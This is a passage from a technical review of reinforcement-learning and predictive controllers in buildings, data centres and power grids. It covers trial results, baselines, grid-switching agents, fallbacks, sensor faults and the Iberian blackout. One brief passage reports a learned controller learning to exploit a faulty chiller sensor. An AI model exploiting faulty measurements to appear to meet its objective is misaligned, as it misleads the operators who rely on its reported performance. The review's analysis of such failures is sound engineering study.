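The researchers alternated MPC with the existing controller in the winter of 2022–23. The RL controller, a modified version of Gnu-RL, ran two winters later, from 23 January to 23 February 2025, so its comparison with the existing controller depends heavily on the adjustment for weather. After removing incomplete days, the researchers had 65 days of data for the existing controller and 23 each for MPC and RL.

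For each controller, they fitted a curve of daily electricity use $E$ against the mean outdoor temperature $T_{\text{out}}$:

$$E=\frac{\beta_0+\beta_1 T_{\text{out}}}{\mathrm{COP}(T_{\text{out}})}$$

The coefficient of performance (COP) is the heat that the heat pump delivers per unit of electricity. Averaged between −7 and 5 °C, the curves give 55.8 kWh a day for the existing controller, 44.7 for MPC and 43.5 for RL. RL saved 22% (95% interval 14 to 30%) and MPC saved 20%.

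#### A colder house

Much of this saving came from keeping the house cooler. The existing controller held 21 °C all day, while the new ones followed a schedule of 20 °C by day and 18 °C at night. The curve fitted for the existing controller reaches zero heating at 15.2 °C outdoors. At −1 °C outdoors, 16.2 degrees below that point, keeping the house 1 °C cooler cuts its heating needs by about 6%. The schedule averages about 1.6 °C below the old setting, so an ordinary programmable thermostat could have saved roughly 10%.

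The researchers then repeated the fit using the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature instead of the outdoor temperature alone. The estimated saving fell to 12.7% for MPC and 7.3% for RL. The interval for RL ran from −1% to 15%, so RL may have run the heat pump no better than the old thermostat did.

The 22% is closer to what the household saved on its heating, but the 7.3% is a better estimate of what learning contributed. The adjusted figure slightly understates that contribution because it leaves out the benefit of choosing the right hours to lower the temperature, such as when everyone is asleep.

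Comfort was also worse under RL. The predicted percentage of people dissatisfied with the temperature, a standard index, averaged 7.6% under the existing controller, 9.3% under MPC and 14% under RL (10% if calculated from the thermostat's reading). MPC adjusted its penalty for discomfort every 12 hours to keep the predicted percentage below 10%, whereas RL used a fixed penalty.

RL performed worst in the first few days, when it set the temperature too low. Occupants reported discomfort on the second day, and RL's daily updates then gave comfort more weight. The MPC trial had no such period, but building an MPC model can also involve experiments that cause discomfort, and these happen before comfort scoring begins.

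#### Copying the thermostat or modelling the house

The RL controller learned a model of the house and copied the existing controller's behaviour from the same month of data. These aims conflict because a good model requires data in which the heating varies a lot, but deliberate variation obscures the behaviour to be copied. The researchers put safety on the first day ahead of accuracy and chose the version that best matched the existing controller's commands. Its temperature predictions had an error of 0.64 °C, compared with 0.41 °C for the MPC model. Other versions predicted temperature better but badly underestimated the effect of the heating.

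During the trial, the model's solar term even became negative, which implied that sunshine cooled the house. But copying clearly helped in one way, because the old controller had rarely used the backup heater and RL learned to avoid it too, although its objective didn't include this.

#### What the thermostat actually did

Neither new controller could control the heat pump directly. Each calculated the best heating power for the next hour, predicted the temperature this would produce, and sent that temperature to the thermostat, rounded to the nearest half degree. The controllers predicted the air temperature in the return duct, while the thermostat used its own, coarser sensor. The thermostat's reading often reached the target early and the heating stopped, so the house used less energy than the RL controller had planned. The RL controller learned from data in which the planned heating and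 the resulting temperature didn't match.

Failed commands cause a similar problem. If a new setpoint never reaches the thermostat, the log pairs that setpoint with a result it didn't cause. The researchers recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the data for training.

Failures of outside software services or the measurement system interrupted RL five times, for about seven days in total. Each repair took half a day to two days of work. The savings exclude most of this lost time because the researchers dropped incomplete days. If the old controller had run for seven days out of 30, a 22% saving on the other 23 days would have averaged about 17% over the month.

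#### Labour

RL was meant to reduce engineering work, and it probably did. The researchers estimate that installing sensors in a new house would take about four days, and setting up the controller would take another five days for MPC or two for RL. Reusing the MPC software for cooling without careful tuning took only two days, but the model wasn't accurate enough to give similar savings.

Six days is still far too long for a house. An engineer-day can cost over $1,000, which the researchers estimate is several years of energy savings in a typical home. In a large building, the same work can be a much smaller share of the energy bill.

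### How much better rules would save

Oak Ridge National Laboratory compared RL with both ordinary and good rules. *ASHRAE Guideline 36*, published by the American society of heating and cooling engineers, is a set of standard control sequences. One of them, trim and respond, gradually moves a setpoint in the direction that saves energy until enough rooms call for more heating or cooling, then moves it back.

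*Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* (2024) describes field tests of conventional control, Guideline 36 rules and reinforcement learning (RL) in a laboratory's commercial test building. Compared with conventional control, the Guideline 36 rules cut average hourly energy use by 45% and RL by 66%. In a calibrated model of a full year, the reductions were 42% and 54%.

On the annual figures, the Guideline 36 rules achieved more than three quarters of RL's 54% saving over the conventional rules. A company that compared RL only with the conventional rules would have credited the whole saving to learning. RL still made a worthwhile improvement, using 21% less energy than the Guideline 36 rules, but the laboratory tested only selected parts of the guideline, so a fuller version might have narrowed the gap.

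The same problem affects a smaller trial at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, tested RL in a 60 m² room with programmed heat sources in place of people and computers. They ran a rule-based controller for 22 days and RL for 9. On mild days, RL saved 16.8%, mainly by opening the outdoor air damper fully and cooling the room with outside air. The rule-based controller kept that damper at 20% whenever the room was in use. Opening it in mild weather is a common rule called economizer control, so the trial doesn't show that learning was necessary.

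On hot days, RL had almost no advantage over rule-based control, although this finding rests on two days of RL and one day of rule-based control. On one of the RL days, RL kept the chilled water too warm as the afternoon heated up, and a separate safety rule had to lower the setpoint after an hour.

An existing controller can leave large savings that need no learning at all. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, modelled the cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge. Its pumps run at fixed speeds that engineers change with the season, and the water flow is 2.9 times the minimum that is thermally safe. The minimum flow follows from the heat $Q$ that the computer produces:

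$$\dot m_{\min}=\frac{Q}{c_p\,(T_{\max}-T_{\text{supply}})}$$

Here $c_p$ is the heat capacity of water and $T_{\max}$ is the highest permitted return temperature. Each of the machine's three cooling loops must satisfy this formula for its own heat and flow. In the simulation, reducing the flow in this way saved 20.4% of the energy. Any learned controller tested against the fixed-speed pumps could show a similar saving just by slowing them down, because they run too fast.

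### Offline RL in a production data centre

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller only on operating records, then tested it in two server rooms of a large commercial data centre in China. Each room has 10 or 11 air-cooling units, which use chilled water to cool the air they blow towards the servers. The existing PID loops controlled each unit separately, while the learned controller set the fan speeds and water valves of several units together. The learned controller ran for more than 2,000 hours in 2024 without breaking a temperature limit.

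The operator let the learned controller run four cooling units at first, then six, then all of them. This is a good example of widening authority in stages, but it made the savings harder to compare. The researchers divided the energy used by the cooling units by the energy used by the servers, and reported that this ratio fell by 14 to 21%.

The most convincing figures come from five consecutive days in May. PID ran for two of them and the learned controller for three, at similar times of day and with similar server loads. When the learned controller ran four or six units, the ratio fell by 14 to 18%. The 20 and 21% figures come from comparing runs in October and November with the same two PID days in May. In one room, the servers drew about 4% more power in November than in May, which lowers the ratio even if the cooling units' consumption stays the same. The units' power fell by about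 19%, while the ratio fell by 21%.

In a longer test, the learned controller ran four units for 14 days from 17 June, and PID ran them for the next 14 days. The learned controller used less energy at every level of server load, but alternating the controllers would have better protected the comparison from changes in the weather or the chilled water.

These percentages cover only the air-cooling units, not the chillers and pumps that supply them. In one room, the units drew about 24 kW to cool servers drawing about 550 kW, so the saving was 4 or 5 kW, less than 1% of the servers' consumption. The learned controller also tended to slow the fans and open the water valves further, which may have shifted a little of the energy use to the pumps.

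It is also unclear how well anyone had tuned the PID loops. Some fans ran at nearly constant speed for long periods, and fan power rises with the cube of speed, so slowing every fan by 6% would cut fan power by about 17%. Engineers could have tried slowing the fans by hand. Zhan and colleagues did compare their method with MPC and other kinds of RL, but on a small test rig with 22 servers and one cooling unit. In six-hour tests on that rig, their method used the least energy of those that stayed within the temperature limit.

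Few studies of data-centre control include live trials. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, September 2026) classifies 28 studies, mostly from their abstracts. Eighteen used simulation alone, and five involved physical equipment or a working facility. The paper also cites a review in which reported savings ranged from 2 to 89% for machine learning and from 5 to 90% for simple heuristics. The studies measured these savings against different baselines and counted different equipment, so the ranges can't show which approach is better.

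## A power grid taken through the same steps

There are fewer live results for power grids than for buildings or process plants, but researchers have compared more than twenty controllers on a public test of one grid task. The task is to relieve overloaded lines by changing how substations connect them.

### Relieving a line without touching a generator

A transmission line that carries too much power overheats and can sag towards the ground. Operators track each line's loading, which is the flow divided by the line's limit. They can't send power down a chosen line, because power divides among all available paths. They usually relieve an overload by redispatch, which means paying some generators to produce less and others to produce more. Switching connections inside a substation also changes the flows, and it costs almost nothing.

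Suppose two generators, producing 80 and 70 MW, supply a city through two lines with limits of 90 MW each. Line 1 opposes the flow half as much as line 2. If both generators and both lines share one busbar (the conductor that joins equipment in a substation), line 1 carries 100 MW, or 111% of its limit, and line 2 carries 50 MW. If an operator moves line 1 and the 80 MW generator to a second busbar, the lines carry 80 and 70 MW, so neither is overloaded. But if line 1 then fails, the 80 MW generator has no connection to the city.

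A substation with two busbars and six connections has 32 possible arrangements, if swapping the busbars doesn't count as a new one. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) uses a grid of 118 substations that allows 72,958 single switching actions, and an operator may need several in a row.

The French grid operator RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019 to test whether RL could make this choice. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes the rules. The simulator advances in five-minute steps, and by default an agent (the competitions' word for a controller) can change one substation and one line per step. A line that stays overloaded for more than a few steps disconnects automatically, which pushes its power onto other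 lines. The run ends when any customer or generator loses its connection.

### Rules around the learned part

Nearly all the agents that van der Sar and colleagues reviewed combine learning with hand-written rules. The most common rule is an activation threshold, which keeps the agent from acting until the most heavily loaded line passes a set value, on average 93% of its limit. The agent then doesn't have to learn that it should leave a healthy grid alone.

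Another rule reconnects a disconnected line as soon as the simulator allows. Many agents also return substations to their normal arrangement, with everything on one busbar, when the highest loading falls below a second threshold, typically around 90%. In the two-line example, returning to it too early would bring back the overload. The normal arrangement is therefore a good resting state but not a safe fallback in an emergency.

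Eight of the 22 agents also learned by imitation. In one 2020 entry, a program tried every action in simulation and kept the 208 that proved useful. A neural network learned to copy the program's choices, and RL then trained the network further. This resembles copying a building's existing controller, except that the network copies a search program that may be too slow to run on a large grid.

### Simulating a switch before making it

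*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) explains that the competitions let agents test an action in simulation before taking it, as an operator would. Dorfer and colleagues, who won in 2022, built their agent around this check. They first cut the 72,958 actions to the 2,000 that a brute-force search had chosen most often. They then trained a neural network to rank these actions, using AlphaZero, a method developed for board games. In AlphaZero, the network learns which moves to propose from a search through many possible sequences of moves.

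The agent acts only when a line is loaded above 98% of its limit. In one version, it simulates the 25 actions its network ranks highest and takes the one that leaves the least overload. The simulation relies on forecasts of demand and generation, so an action that works in simulation can still fail when the agent takes it.

### How much the learning adds

Dorfer and colleagues tested several versions on 520 simulated weeks in which lines also failed at random. The table shows the share of time steps for which each version kept the grid running.

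| Controller | Steps survived |
|---|---|
| No action | 19.2% |
| Network's first choice, without simulation | 50.4% |
| Simulation of all 2,000 actions, without learning | 61.1% |
| Network proposes 25 actions, simulation chooses | 65.3% |
| Redispatch and curtailment of renewables only | 74.5% |
| Network proposes 5 actions, combined with redispatch | 82.1% |

Adding simulation to the network improved its result by about 15 points, while adding the network to simulation improved that result by about 4 points. The network also cut the average time per step from 153 to 34 milliseconds. Its proposals did better than the full search, probably because the search looks only one step ahead and some actions help at first but cause trouble later.

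On a smaller grid, learning did not improve survival. Van der Sar and colleagues ran agents for simulated four-week periods on a grid of 14 substations. A search without learning, which simulated 133 actions and chose the best, completed every period. An agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RL method, completed 78.6% of them. The best settings from their other experiments raised this to 94.0%, and the best variant reached 97.8%.

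Much of that improvement can come from a single number in a rule, the activation threshold. When van der Sar and colleagues raised the threshold from the 95% used in training to 99%, without retraining the agents, the share of completed periods rose from 78.6% to 91.6%. Agents trained and run at 80% completed only 13.0% of periods.

Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, report a similar pattern for tree search, which simulates sequences of actions. Search without learned guidance survived 89.5% of steps on the 14-substation grid, and search guided by a learned policy survived 89.9%. Replacing a complicated reward with a simple one, 1 for each step survived and 0 for failure, raised the AlphaZero agent's survival from 92.8% to 98.4%. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the "intelligence" may lie more in search and physical rules than in the learned policy. They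 didn't compare their method with a one-step search like van der Sar's, so it is unclear whether a grid this small needed the more elaborate method.

The 2022 competition results are consistent with this. The second- and third-placed entries used no learning, and the second-placed team had tried RL without getting better results.

The case for learning is stronger on large grids, because exhaustive search becomes slow. On the 14-substation grid, the search took 370 milliseconds each time it acted, while PPO took 2 milliseconds. If the search took as long per action on the larger grid, checking all 72,958 actions would take almost three and a half minutes of a five-minute step, and checking every pair of actions would take far too long. A learned policy is useful there for shortlisting actions.

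These results don't show that an agent can cope when lines fail often. Van der Sar and colleagues repeated their tests with an opponent that disconnected lines, and no agent completed a period. The search survived 9.0% of steps and the best PPO agent 8.6%. Under these attacks, removing the reconnection rule from one trained agent cut its survival from 4.7% to 2.4%. The attacks may have been unreasonably harsh, since losing certain lines makes this grid almost impossible to operate.

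### When switching isn't enough

If no switch relieves the overload, the natural fallback is redispatch, which operators already use. Dorfer and colleagues' combined agent compares the two and chooses switching if both would work. If neither works alone, it takes the five best switching actions, calculates a redispatch for each, and chooses the best pair. Keeping several candidates was worthwhile because the top-ranked switching action was the best partner for redispatch only 65% of the time.

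The combined agent changed generation by an average of 396 MW per step, 60% less than the 988 MW for redispatch and curtailment without switching, and it kept the grid running longer. A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023), adds a setting that lets operators limit switching to cases where it has a substantial benefit over redispatch.

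The 2021 competition also tested handing over to a person. Agents could raise an alarm when they predicted that they would fail, and they scored points if the alarm came in good time and named the right part of the grid. Alarms were limited to discourage agents from raising them constantly. Raising a useful alarm is harder than detecting an overload, because it must give the operator enough time to understand the problem and fix it.

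### Voltage controllers with a guaranteed shape

Switching can wait a few minutes, but voltage can change within seconds when a cloud passes over solar panels. This leaves a learned controller for solar inverters little time to simulate each command before sending it. Engineers can instead restrict the shape of the function the controller learns, so that any function it could learn in training keeps the voltage stable.

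Let $e_i$ be the voltage at inverter $i$ minus its target. The inverter changes the reactive power it absorbs at a rate $u_i(e_i)$, where $u_i$ is the learned function. In a simplified linear model of the grid, with demand and sunshine held constant,

$$\dot e=-X\,u(e)$$

The matrix $X$ describes how much absorption at each inverter lowers the voltage at every other. Engineers require each $u_i$ to be zero at the target and to rise with the voltage. Now define

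$$V=\sum_i\int_0^{e_i}u_i(s)\,ds,\qquad \dot V=u^\top\dot e=-u^\top X\,u$$

$V$ is zero when all voltages are at their targets and positive otherwise. If $X$ is positive definite, which means that $u^\top X u$ is positive for every nonzero $u$, then $V$ keeps falling until the voltages reach their targets. $V$ is then a Lyapunov function, like the one used to find a recoverable region. A neural network has the required rising shape if its internal functions rise and its weights can't be negative, so RL can adjust the weights freely within that restriction.

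Each inverter needs to measure only its own voltage, whereas the residual volt-var learner described earlier needed measurements from the whole network. The proof doesn't require knowing the values in $X$. But it assumes that inverters respond continuously and have spare capacity, and real inverters measure and act in steps.

At full output, the earlier inverter lowers the voltage by 0.02 per unit. If it changes its absorption by $k e$ at each step, as a fraction of its maximum, each step multiplies the voltage error by $1-0.02k$. The error halves at each step with $k=25$, but with $k=120$ it is multiplied by −1.4, so it changes sign and grows. If ten such inverters sit at the same point on the grid, the factor becomes $1-0.2k$, and $k=25$ now multiplies the error by −4. A controller that is stable alone can therefore be unstable when its neighbours use it too. To prevent this, engineers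 also have to limit the slope, which does require an estimate of $X$.

Stability also doesn't guarantee that the voltage stays within its limits on the way to the target. Su and colleagues list Lyapunov methods among those that can guarantee hard limits in theory, but warn that model errors and uncertainty in demand and renewable output can break such guarantees on a real grid.

### Shedding load in an emergency

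After a fault, stalled air-conditioner motors can draw so much current that the voltage stays low for many seconds. If it doesn't recover, the grid may collapse, so the last resort is to disconnect some customers, which is called load shedding. Conventional relays disconnect a fixed amount of load when the local voltage stays too low for a set time. A learned controller could instead decide how much to disconnect at each location as the voltage recovers.

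Hossain, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a controller for a simulated grid with 300 buses. Detailed simulation of a grid in the seconds after a fault is slow, so they trained a neural network to predict the simulator's output and used that network for most of the learning. Imitation gave the policy a better start than random behaviour. As the policy changed, they collected new data from the simulator and retrained the prediction network.

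This cut the number of simulator samples by 97.5% and training time by 87.7% compared with learning directly in the simulator. These figures don't measure how well the controller protects the grid. Hossain and colleagues describe its performance on new operating conditions and faults as satisfactory compared with a leading method that learned without a prediction network.

The prediction network must stay accurate over many steps. An error of 0.001 per unit in the same direction at each step adds up to 0.05 after 50 steps, enough to make a dangerously low voltage look acceptable. To reduce this drift, Hossain and colleagues trained the network on sequences in which it had to continue from its own predictions. They warn that performance falls drastically if the policy reaches conditions missing from the network's training data. The simulator also has to represent the motors correctly, because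 the network reproduces any errors in the simulator. On a real grid, the conventional relays should stay in service in case the learned controller sheds too little load.

### What has reached real control rooms

The clearest example of live use is GridOptions, an advisory tool that the Dutch grid operator TenneT developed with the software company Artelys and TU Delft. It recommends substation switching to prevent overloads later the same day or the next day (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, *GridOptions Tool*). *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room.

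GridOptions shows operators several plans with the advantages and disadvantages of each, and operators choose one and carry it out themselves. It finds the plans by optimisation rather than with a learned policy, so it is evidence that operators can work with switching advice, but not that reinforcement learning gives good advice. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say the tool still needs measures of its uncertainty and reliability, and that more automatic modes should wait until it has proved reliable.

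TenneT and Artelys have continued in this direction. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) plan switching a day ahead by exhaustive enumeration and by an evolutionary search. Their objectives include minimizing switching actions and time away from the normal arrangement, similar to the rules that competition agents follow.

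In its *Network Topology Optimisation* project, Britain's system operator, NESO, similarly found that such tools were used only in test environments or for limited support in control rooms, and that only a handful of operators were in the early stages of using machine learning. NESO expects the tools to become a daily part of operations as decision support.

A pilot in China's Jiangsu province did use RL. Its software ran in the provincial control centre and exchanged data with the grid's management system every five minutes, proposing settings to regulate voltage and reduce losses. The developers evaluated it by simulating the effect of its commands on snapshots of the real grid. This is good evidence that the software could process live data fast enough, but weaker evidence of how the grid would respond over months of closed-loop control.

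Tests that connect real control hardware to a simulated grid, like the microgrid experiment by Damare and colleagues, are a step between simulation and live control. Engineers can use them to find communication delays without putting customers at risk, but not to find errors in the model of the grid.

There is therefore little public evidence of learned controllers running transmission grids in closed loop, and none comparable to that from the BCOOLER trials or the column at Yokkaichi.

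### What holds back closed-loop control

Speed is one obstacle. Voltage control happens too fast for the operator review that was the first step at Yokkaichi. Slower tasks leave time for review, but the calculations can take too long. According to NESO, methods that model alternating current fully are still too slow for use within the day. Faster linear methods are good enough for overloads but leave out voltage and reactive power.

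Operators also follow the N−1 standard, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. If two identical parallel lines are each at 60% loading and one fails, the other goes to 120%, so an agent that waits until a line reaches 98% would act far too late. Checking Dorfer and colleagues' 25 candidate actions against the loss of each of the grid's 186 lines would take 4,650 further simulations.

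Protection relays act independently of any agent. They respond to local measurements, using settings that engineers calculated for particular arrangements of the grid. Splitting a substation changes the currents that flow during a fault, so a relay may trip too late or disconnect the wrong line even though the new arrangement looked fine in a power-flow simulation. Engineers have to check the relay settings for every arrangement the agent may choose, which is a good reason to limit the agent to a short list of arrangements.

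A mistake also affects everyone connected to the grid. A data centre operator can try a learned controller on just four cooling units, but a change at one substation alters flows across a region. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that regulation of critical systems also sets requirements for human oversight. Dorfer and colleagues propose a control-room assistant in which the agent ranks switching actions, and the operator tests them in simulation and decides which one to carry out.

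## How these arrangements fail in use

Published accounts of learned controllers describe few failures. All 104 papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed reported benefits, while only 13 discussed costs or difficulties. The reviewers say that impressive results are generally easier to publish. A company that abandons a pilot also has little reason to write about it. The documented cases can therefore show what goes wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

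### Commands that never reached the equipment

*Long-term experimental evaluation and comparison of advanced controls for HVAC systems* (2024) describes more than five months of tests in a real building. One controller used reinforcement learning (RL), and the other two used forms of predictive control. Most control failures came from communication through the API (application programming interface), the software link that carries commands between programs. The algorithms themselves did well, with RL using 48% less energy than the baseline and the two predictive controllers using 30.6% and more than 50% less.

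A lost command usually does little harm under a fixed controller, which measures again at the next step and sends another. A controller that learns while it runs also adds the failed step to its training data. Suppose raising a setpoint by 1 °C warms a room by 0.5 °C in an hour, but one command in five never arrives. In the log, the room then warms by an average of only 0.4 °C per degree. To warm the room by 1 °C, a controller trained on this log raises the setpoint by 2.5 °C instead of 2 °C, and the room overshoots by 0.25 °C whenever the command does arrive. If commands fail mostly on busy afternoons, the controller may also learn that heating works poorly in the afternoon.

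When a command does not take effect, the thermostat keeps its last setpoint, so people in the room may not notice. The failure appears only as a difference between the command in the log and the setpoint on the device. Reading the setpoint back from the device, as the researchers in the Indiana house recommend, would reveal this difference.

The timing of the read-back matters, though. *Deploying advanced supervisory control strategies* reports delays of up to 9 minutes in an occupied commercial building in eastern Tennessee during the summer of 2024. If a controller there acted every 5 minutes, a read-back after 1 minute could report a failure when the command was only late, and the controller might send its next command before the first one arrived. The log should therefore record when the equipment adopted each setpoint as well as when the controller sent it.

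A read-back also can't detect a jammed valve or a failed pump. The device holds the right setpoint, but the equipment doesn't follow it, so the learner gets the same misleading data. A power or flow measurement would reveal the fault.

Interruptions can disrupt a controller's training even when every command is delivered correctly. According to *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, lost data and restarts did this to the RL controller during the month in Indiana. The MPC controller avoided this problem because it didn't learn while it ran.

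### One wrong reading in every layer

A faulty sensor is harder to deal with than a lost command, because the learned controller, the monitor and the fallback may all rely on it. Suppose the temperature sensor in the server hall from the earlier examples drifts until it reads 2 °C too low. The monitor switches to the fallback at a reading of 23.5 °C, when the hall is actually at 25.5 °C. The hall keeps warming at 0.5 °C a minute for seven more minutes and reaches 29 °C, 2 °C over the limit. The fallback then keeps the hall 2 °C warmer than its setpoint. Everything except the sensor has worked as designed, and the log shows no violation because it records the sensor's low readings.

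Only an independent measurement can expose such a fault. If a second sensor disagrees with the first, at least one is wrong, and a third usually shows which. Engineers can also check the readings against conservation of energy. Water that flows at 20 kg a second and warms by 6 °C carries away about 500 kW. If the servers draw 500 kW but the sensors show the water warming by only 4 °C, the readings account for only 334 kW, so a temperature or flow sensor is probably wrong.

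Learning can worsen the effects of a sensor fault, because the controller may learn to exploit it, as BCOOLER did with a chiller sensor that disagreed with the one on the main pipe. Daily retraining can also hide slow sensor drift. The model adapts to the drifting readings and keeps predicting them accurately, so an alarm based on prediction errors never goes off.

### Limits nobody had written down

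The BCOOLER engineers found missing and conflicting constraints during their trials, when facility managers and Trane's staff were available to help resolve them. In conventional plants, a missing requirement can stay hidden until an accident.

On 13 February 2024, all four units at Loy Yang A, an Australian coal power station, stopped generating after a series of voltage dips on the grid. According to WattClarity's *Final incident report on the power system incident of 13th February 2024*, a trip started the same run-down sequence on every unit about 20 seconds after the last dip. Output fell to zero over 45 seconds. The market operator, AEMO, called the response undesirable but found it complied with the station's performance standards. It advised other coal stations to check their coal conveyor settings for similar risks.

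A shield that enforced those standards would have allowed the shutdown. Engineers who take a learned controller's limits from existing documents will copy any such gap. A test with a single voltage dip could easily have missed the problem at Loy Yang A, but a test with several dips in quick succession might have exposed it. Simulated tests of a learned controller should therefore include sequences of faults. Each time an operator objects to a proposal during silent running, engineers should check whether the objection reflects a limit that belongs in the shield.

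### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, traces the blackout to a combination of conventional equipment, settings, rules and procedures. No learned controller was at fault, so the case is useful here only as a test of the assumption that existing controls are a safe fallback.

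Most renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in proportion to the real power they produced. For example, a plant that absorbs 20 MVAr while producing 100 MW absorbs only 10 MVAr when its output falls to 50 MW, and the lost absorption raises the grid's voltage. A plant following a volt-var curve would respond by absorbing more, but a plant at a fixed power factor does not respond to voltage. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, notes that Spain had for many years required these plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used the capability.

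Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reconstructs what followed. From 12:32, voltages rose as large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped on high voltage, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost another 727 MW, and then 928 MW within the next two seconds. Each loss removed more reactive power absorption, which raised the voltage and caused further disconnections. The last link to France disconnected at 12:33:24.

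#### Voltage control that existed on paper

Large conventional power stations should have helped hold the voltage down. Spanish rules required their reactive power to match a reference value at least 75% of the time, but several stations fell short. ENTSO-E found that the rules did not specify how stations should respond to rapid changes and set no financial penalty for missing the target. According to pv magazine, operators also had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied.

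Shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, could have lowered the voltage as well. Operators had to connect them by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was in use. Operators had disconnected some shortly before, when grid oscillations had lowered the voltage, and had no time to reconnect them.

An established procedure had also reduced the margin. Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations by following a common protocol that included reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this raised the voltage. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) recommends that other countries check their own established procedures for similar side effects as their grids change.

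#### Protection and emergency plans

Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, while the harmonised European limit is 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, so the margin was at most 5 kV. Some plants had set their protection to trip at lower voltages than these, and some tripped without the delay that would have kept them connected through a brief spike.

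The automatic emergency plans then worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. Power Magazine explains that their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, which makes the frequency fall. The plans respond by disconnecting customers, which reduces the load on the lines and tends to raise their voltage, so this is a poor remedy when the voltage is already too high.

Suppose a learned controller had been running some of Spain's solar inverters on the day of the blackout, with a fixed power factor as its fallback. A monitor could have detected the abnormal voltage and switched to the fallback at the right moment, and still made matters worse, because the fallback didn't respond to voltage. The learned controller might have done no better, and one blackout isn't enough to show which kind of control is safer. But years of ordinary service had not shown that fixed power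 factor control could handle a rapid rise in voltage. Agora Energiewende, a German energy think tank, says the safety margins had also narrowed over time and nobody had corrected this.

#### Finding the weakness earlier

Most of these faults were detectable before the blackout. Measurements could show which power stations missed their reactive power targets, and inspections could reveal the wrong protection settings. The panel recommends automatic control of the reactors and routine checks after every unexpected generator trip, even if the grid rides through it. Its simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

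A fallback in a building can deteriorate in the same unnoticed way. The server hall's switching threshold of 23.5 °C assumes that the fallback restores cooling in 6 minutes and that the sensor reading is 1 minute old. If a worn pump or a changed setting has lengthened the restart to 12 minutes, the hall reaches

$$23.5+0.5\,(12+1)=30\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

instead of 27 °C. The monitor would give no warning, because its calculation still contains the old figure. Engineers can find the fault only by timing a real restart, preferably under heavy load, and they should repeat the test after maintenance.

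### Why safeguards fail together

Engineers often add a second safeguard because they know the first is imperfect. If each fails once in 100 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables both. With $p$ as the failure probability of each safeguard and $\beta$ as the shared fraction, the chance that both fail is

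$$\beta p+\left((1-\beta)p\right)^2=0.001+0.009^2\approx 0.0011$$

That is about once in 1,000 demands, roughly ten times the rate calculated by assuming independent failures. The figure of one-tenth is only an illustration, since the real fraction depends on the plant.

A third safeguard exposed to the same shared cause would help little. Three independent safeguards would fail together once in a million demands, but these three would still fail together about once in 1,000. Separating the safeguards is more effective. If it cut the fraction of failures that have a shared cause from a tenth to a hundredth, two safeguards would fail together about once in 5,000 demands.

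In a plant, the shared cause could be a thermometer, a network switch or a power supply. It could also be a mistaken assumption about the plant that the same engineers built into both the shield and the monitor. On 13 February 2024, the four units at Loy Yang A went offline together, so they were not four separate sources of power.

Safeguards can fail together even when they share no parts. Suppose two cooling systems are each needed once a day. Neither fails on ordinary days, but each fails one time in ten on the hottest tenth of days, so each fails on one day in 100 on average. Even if their failures on hot days are independent, both fail on one hot day in 100, or one day in 1,000. Multiplying their yearly average failure rates would give only one day in 10,000.

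The Spanish cascade was worse than either example because each disconnection made the next more likely. Once it began, multiplying the plants' separate failure rates would not have given a meaningful estimate of the chance that they would fail together.

Engineers can look for shared causes of failure by disabling one thing at a time and checking what still works. If unplugging a network switch stops the learned controller and also cuts off the monitor's temperature reading, the controller and monitor are less separate than they appear in the design drawings. At Yokkaichi or in the BCOOLER plants, the most useful test for this purpose would have been to remove something both controllers needed, rather than only switching between them.

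### Operators who switch it off or lose practice

A controller that works properly can still go out of use. Henze, Kircher and Braun (2024), in *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?*, report that a few complaints from occupants or one frustrated building operator can end a project, however large its savings. Many operators have also seen earlier suppliers promise to "optimise" their buildings and then fail to deliver.

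Large suppliers have also given up on MPC. To the knowledge of Henze and colleagues, Siemens ended its work on MPC for commercial buildings around 2016, and Johnson Controls dissolved its MPC team around 2019. Both programmes concerned MPC rather than RL, and neither is a documented safety failure. After testing MPC on five floors of an office building, researchers concluded that savings on running costs alone probably wouldn't justify the initial investment in everyday projects.

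A project at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory ended more usefully. Model predictive control (MPC) reduced the energy use of an office building's rooftop units by about 40% over 31 test days. The laboratory's facilities engineers then wrote simple schedules that imitated MPC and achieved much of the saving with far less complexity. The advanced controller thus helped improve the existing one, and the operators had rules they could read.

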